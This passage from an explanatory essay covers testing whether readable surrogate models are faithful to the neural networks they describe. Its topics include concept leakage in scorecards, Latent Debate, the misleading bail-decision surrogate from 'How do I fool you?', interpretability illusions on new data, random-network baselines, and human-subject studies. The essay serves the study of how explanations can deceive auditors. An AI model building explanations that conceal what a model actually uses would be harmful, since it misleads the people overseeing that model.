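Most cases were less clear. Averaged over the six tasks, the score moved in the predicted direction 61% of the time after the targeted deletions and 48% after the random ones. The difference held on every task, so the readings identify words that matter. But the prediction still failed in about four cases out of ten, and many texts were unsuitable for the test (only 219 of the 600 comments in the toxicity task qualified). Deleting words can also change several variables at once, so a more direct test would change one variable inside the classifier, as Gurnee and colleagues did with "Soccer" and "Rugby" in Claude.

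### Better agreement from less accurate variables

The small text model was also meant to supply the 16 variables so that the scorecard could run without the classifier. The researchers trained it once on the variables alone and once on the variables together with the classifier's output probabilities. In both cases they left the scorecard's words and weights unchanged.

| Where the variables come from | Agreement with the classifier | Match with the true variables (F1) |
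|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own activations | 88.8% | Exact |
| Text model trained on the variables | 91.1% | 0.686 |
| Text model trained on the variables and the classifier's probabilities | 93.3% | 0.655 |

The scorecard matches the classifier more often when its inputs are wrong, because the errors usually move its total towards the classifier's answer. When the text model's errors changed the total, they moved it in that direction 86% of the time after the first kind of training and 91% after the second. On the Twilight sentence, the text model trained on the variables alone left out "amazing" and switched on seven additional negative words, which took the total from −2.255 to −8.782.

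This is a form of concept leakage. Someone reading the second printout would see a list of negative words that all seem to confirm the verdict, but the classifier's activations did not contain most of them. A text model trained to copy the classifier directly, without named variables, agreed with it 92.8% of the time. The named variables therefore did not reduce fidelity here, but the high fidelity is not evidence in their favour either.

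The original variables could also encode the classifier's answer, even though words like "positive" are banned. Gao and colleagues offer some evidence against this. At layer 14, the final answer is barely readable at the end of the prompt, where the label logits agree with it on 55% to 60% of texts for sentiment, film reviews and toxicity. Scorecards that use only words from that layer agree with it on 83% to 89%. But those words come from positions inside the text, where an answer could form before it reaches the end of the prompt. When the researchers ignored readings at punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits, fidelity fell from 90.5% to 84.7% for toxic comments. Punctuation isn't toxic in itself, so some of the variables probably reflect a summary of the preceding words.

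### Latent Debate reads only two words

Chen, Yin and Toni (2025), in *Latent Debate*, use the vocabulary in the opposite way, reading only the words "True" and "False". They ask a language model whether a claim is true or false, and apply the logit lens to the last few tokens of the prompt in every layer except the final one. Each reading becomes an "argument" with an initial strength τ between −1 (false) and 1 (true), weighted by the importance of its token.

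Arguments then influence those they connect to in the next steps of the network. If E is the sum of the strengths of the arguments that feed into one, its final strength is

σ = tanh(E) + τ(1 − tanh(|E|))

For example, with τ = 0.2 and E = −0.5, σ is about −0.35, so a weak argument for "true" has become one for "false". The surrogate's answer is the sign at the end of the chain, and it matched the answer of the language model LLaMA-13B on up to 97% of claims.

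These inputs are easy to understand, but each one is an early version of the model's answer. The surrogate can show at which layers the model favours "true" or "false", and Chen and colleagues found that strong disagreement in the middle layers was the best sign of a wrong answer. But the surrogate can't show what in the claim made the model favour one answer. J-Miner's rules are more likely to show this, because they exclude the words for the answers.

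### Beyond small classifiers

The largest model in the J-Miner experiments has about 4 billion parameters, and all the models tested choose from a short list of labels. Nobody has yet tried the method on a large general-purpose model or on open-ended writing, where the model chooses each new token from its whole vocabulary. A surrogate for open-ended writing would need rules for a great many outputs, and the relevant words might change from one sentence to the next.

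Experiments on Claude show that large models contain readable words, but the part of the activations that Gurnee and colleagues could describe with a few vocabulary directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. That part had most of the influence on what Claude reported about its own thoughts, while other processing went on without it. In one experiment, Claude was given a passage set in the past and predicted the next word in the right tense, yet "past" never appeared among the top words. It appeared only when the researchers asked when the events took place. A surrogate built from the top words during the prediction task would have had no input called "past", although the model was using the tense.

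## How can we tell whether a readable surrogate is true of the network?

A surrogate whose inputs have clear names can still be wrong about the network, and the names make the error harder to notice. People are more likely to believe a rule about missed payments than one about x₇, because missed payments sound like a reason for a decision.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a misleading surrogate on purpose. They first wrote a classifier for bail decisions that labeled defendants risky or not risky, partly by race and gender. They then had a program fit if-then rules to its answers. The program could not use race or gender, and it earned credit for using features that people expect to see, such as earlier failures to appear in court. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier if they saw these rules than if they saw the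 classifier itself. (The classifier was also a set of readable rules, so the researchers could check that experts distrusted it once they knew how it worked.)

The trick works when the permitted features reveal enough about the forbidden ones. Lakkaraju and Bastani's analysis implies that some surrogate without the forbidden features disagrees with the classifier on at most this share of cases:

L + 2ε_R + ε_A

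Here L is how often the best surrogate that may use any feature disagrees with the classifier. ε_R is how often the classifier disagrees with its best substitute that avoids the forbidden features. ε_A is how much fidelity a surrogate of that substitute loses by avoiding those features too. If L, ε_R and ε_A are 3%, 2% and 1%, the total is 8%. Anyone who accepts surrogates with 90% fidelity would then accept one that conceals the classifier's use of race.

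### Two trees with the same fidelity

A surrogate can mislead without anyone intending it. Suppose a bank charges a late fee whenever a customer misses a payment, and its network receives both the missed payment and the fee as inputs. Among 1,000 held-out applicants, 300 have a missed payment and a fee, and the network rejects exactly those 300. Surrogate tree A rejects anyone with a missed payment, while surrogate tree B rejects anyone with a late fee.

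| Missed payment | Late fee | Applicants | Tree A | Tree B | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 300 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| No | No | 700 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Yes | No | 0 | Refuse | Approve | Unknown |
| No | Yes | 0 | Approve | Refuse | Unknown |

Both trees have 100% fidelity, and each has a single test on a feature that applicants understand. But they imply different advice for applicants. According to tree B, an applicant who persuades the bank to waive the fee will get the loan, while according to tree A the waiver makes no difference.

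The network might refuse people for the missed payment, for the fee, for either one, or only for the two together. In the last two cases, both trees are wrong. Another million applicants of the same kind would not show which case is true, but an analyst can find out by editing two records. The analyst deletes the fee from a record with a missed payment, adds a fee to a record with neither, and runs the network on both.

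The correlation doesn't have to be perfect to cause problems. If the network uses only missed payments, and 10 of the 1,000 applicants have a missed payment but no fee, tree B still has 99% fidelity.

The edited records describe people who don't exist, but the network's answers about them will matter as soon as the bank stops charging late fees, because real customers will then have records like these.

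There are therefore three things to test:

1. Does the surrogate agree with the network on held-out cases like those used to fit it?
2. Does it still agree on cases of a new kind, or on cases that somebody has altered?
3. When somebody changes an activation inside the network, does the output change as the surrogate implies?

Most published fidelity figures come from test 1.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

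Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, compared small transformers with simplified versions of them on familiar and unfamiliar data. They trained the first transformers on 200,000 sequences of brackets, with 20 types nested up to ten deep. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket that can come next is ")". They tested the models on predicting closing brackets whose opening brackets were at least ten positions back.

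The transformer finds the partner through attention. At each position it computes a list of numbers called a query, compares it with a list called a key at every earlier position, and takes most of its information from the best matches. Here each list has 32 numbers. The researchers simplified this step in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions along which the keys and queries vary most, and discarded the rest.
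- They sorted the keys and the queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They made the model attend only to the single best match.

Researchers often study simplified versions of a model to work out what it does. Friedman and colleagues instead put each simplified version back into the transformer and checked whether the predictions stayed the same. They found the directions and clusters from 1,000 training sequences, while the single-match rule needs no data.

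With only four directions, the simplified model almost always made the same prediction as the original when the pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original remained nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. When the nesting went deeper than in training, the original was still right about 75% of the time. Even with eight directions, the simplified model did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded, so someone who had studied only the simplified model would have wrongly predicted that the original would fail too.

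The single-match rule erred in the opposite direction. It agreed closely with the original network except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the network. Like the formulas for the Lorenz system, it was a worse surrogate there because it modeled the task better than the network did.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified models keep coarse features and lose fine ones. One of the strongest directions encodes whether the nesting depth is odd or even, which rules out many wrong partners and may be enough for easy sequences. Deeper nesting may depend on directions that vary little in the training data, so a simplification fitted to that data would discard them.

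They found a similar gap in larger transformers that predict the next character of computer code. These had learned only from Java, and the researchers simplified one attention head at a time. Agreement with the original was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head that seems to help copy words from earlier in the program. With 16 of its 64 directions left, the model agreed with the original on 75% of characters in repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in other languages. (These figures cover only characters that the original predicted correctly.)

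There was no gap for Java programs with deeper nesting, or in a task where the model had to use the verb "jump" in new combinations. The models were also small. But the results show that agreement on familiar data cannot replace a test on new data. A tree fitted to familiar cases could also fail on new ones, because it can copy a coarse feature that happens to be sufficient for the familiar cases.

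Adding unfamiliar cases to the data used for fitting may help, though the surrogate could still miss a feature that varies little. The analyst also can't then use those cases as a test, and needs a different kind of unfamiliar case for that.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number that would match by chance.

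*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because many methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. These methods include sparse autoencoders and classifiers that read a concept from activations. The researchers tested such classifiers on BERT, Google's 2018 language model. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to tell from the activations whether a film review was positive or negative. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer. The researchers then repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the real BERT's results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies at any layer.

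This accuracy may reflect only which words a review contains, as with the "Monday" feature in a random network, so it doesn't show that BERT had learned anything about sentiment.

The comparison does not reject everything. BERT's middle layers beat the random copies at revealing whether a word is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. In Pythia-160m, another small language model, the last layers beat random ones at revealing where in the world a named place is. To judge such results, the researchers count how many of B random networks fit at least as well as the real one:

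p = (1 + number of random networks that fit at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks does as well, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

An analyst who builds a surrogate from concepts such as "striped" can run the same check on each concept model. If "striped" is just as easy to read from a random network, the concept model gives information about the photograph but not about what the network learned. The check is less useful for judging the finished surrogate's fidelity, because a tree that imitates a random network's outputs well is still an accurate description of that network.

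### Explanation as estimation

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats every explanation as a surrogate that somebody estimates from limited data, much as a pollster estimates support for a party. It asks researchers to state three choices:

- the class of surrogates they will consider, such as trees with at most 15 tests
- the questions the surrogate should answer, and how often each kind comes up, such as "What does the network output for this applicant?" or "What would it output if this hidden unit were 0?"
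- a measure D of the error between the surrogate's answer and the network's

The best surrogate s in the class is the one with the lowest average error:

L(s) = average of D(network's answer to q, s's answer to q) over questions q

If the questions concern only the outputs on held-out cases, and D is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, then L is 1 minus the fidelity. The explanation is identifiable if a single surrogate has the lowest L. Trees A and B both have an L of 0 on the bank's 1,000 applicants, so the explanation isn't identifiable, and an honest analyst would report both trees. Asking about edited records as well helps because adding questions can reduce, but never increase, the number of surrogates with perfect scores.

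Even a surrogate that matches the network on every possible input can be wrong about what happens inside it. In one example, a network has a single input, X, which is either on or off. Two hidden units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is on if either unit is on. In one surrogate, X switches on A, A switches on the output, and B is left out. Another surrogate includes B and leaves out A. Both give the right output whether X is on or off.

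Here, preferring the simplest surrogate rules out the correct description, which includes both units, and leaves a tie between two incorrect ones. Deleting a unit can also mislead. Without A, the output stays the same because B takes over, so an analyst might conclude that A has no effect.

Forcing A on while X is off turns the network's output on. The surrogate that mentions only B predicts that the output stays off, so the test refutes it. Forcing B on refutes the other surrogate in the same way. It is obvious which changes to try in this network. In a large network with many redundant routes, nobody knows this in advance, and the researchers describe finding the right changes as an open problem.

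### Can a reader predict the output?

None of these tests involves a reader, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly leaves out studies of what people understand. One way to measure understanding is to show people an explanation, then ask them to predict the model's output on new cases.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, did this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. The model predicted the prices of apartments in New York. In its shorter version it was the formula

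price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The longer version used eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online saw the short or the long version, with its formula either visible or hidden, or had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, which the researchers chose so that both versions gave the same rounded predictions on nearly all of them. Any difference between the groups therefore came mainly from how the model was presented.

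People who saw the short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. Going by the reported test statistic, their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than that of the other groups with a model. People who saw the long formula, with its eight coefficients, did worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but it had the same result in a second experiment with 750 people.

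Being able to predict the model did not help people catch its mistakes. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula valued it at about $1.5 million because it adds the full value of every bathroom. People who could see a formula corrected this overestimate less than people who could not. The difference almost disappeared in a later experiment when a note on the screen pointed out the unusual layout, which suggests that the details of the formula had distracted people. An auditor who understands a surrogate may also need help to notice what is odd about it.

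The experiments varied the number of features and whether people saw the formula, but every feature had a plain name. To test whether the features mean anything to readers, a study would need to show them the original input, such as the applicant's file, a photograph or a text, and withhold the feature values. Someone given the values of x₂, x₇ and x₁₁ for a new applicant can work out the loan tree's answer even if the feature names are removed, so a test that supplied the values would show only that people can follow a tree.

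### Few researchers test readers

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned some kind of evaluation by people in the title or abstract. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested a method on people.

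The true share is probably higher, because a paper can include a study with people without mentioning it in the abstract. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five included an evaluation with users. But many of the tests that Suh and colleagues read themselves were weak. Thirteen of their 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Others only asked people whether they found the method explainable, and the bail experts might well have said yes to that question.

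Papers on extracting surrogates often don't report testing them with readers. Bastani and colleagues tested their diabetes tree on students, and Wan and colleagues surveyed people about their tree of named classes. But Craven and Shavlik counted nodes instead, and neither Frosst and Hinton nor Gao and colleagues reported a test with readers. Such papers can miss problems like the one Zytek and colleagues found when they worked with child-welfare screeners, who had trouble with the features in a way that no fidelity figure would have shown.

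### A protocol for one surrogate

Gao and colleagues' scorecard for toxic comments, which uses 16 words read from a classifier's activations, is a good candidate for a full set of tests. Steps 1 to 4 below test whether the scorecard is true of the classifier, and steps 5 and 6 test whether people understand the scorecard.

1. **Ordinary comments.** Compare the two models on new comments from the same source. Gao and colleagues have already done this.
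2. **Unfamiliar comments.** Compare them on comments from another website, and on comments where someone has disguised the insults with odd spellings. Report each figure separately, because an average could hide a failure on one kind.
3. **Causes.** Weaken one word's direction in the classifier's activations and check whether its score moves as the scorecard's weight implies. Repeat this with random directions for comparison. Gao and colleagues' word deletions were a less direct version of this test.
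4. **Rivals.** Refit the scorecard on several random halves of the data, and keep every version whose fidelity is within a percentage point of the best. If "hate" appears in only half of these versions, the evidence doesn't show that the classifier relies on it.
5. **Recognition.** Give people the 16 names and some new comments, and ask which variables are on. Score their answers against the actual readings.
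6. **Prediction.** Give people the scorecard and new comments, without the readings, and ask what the scorecard will answer. Give a second group the same scorecard with its words replaced by w₁ to w₁₆.

Anyone can recognise many toxic comments without help, so step 6 needs the second group to measure how well people do without the names. Any advantage the first group has over it comes from the names. The test should also include plenty of comments that the scorecard gets wrong, because people can succeed on the others by judging the comments themselves.

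In step 6, people's answers should be scored against the scorecard, not the classifier. A poor score against the classifier could mean either that people misunderstood the scorecard or that the scorecard misdescribes the classifier. Suppose people match the scorecard on 80% of comments, and the scorecard matches the classifier on 90% of the same comments. People then match the classifier on between 70% and 90% of them, depending on how many of their mistakes about the scorecard fall on comments where the scorecard is wrong about the classifier.
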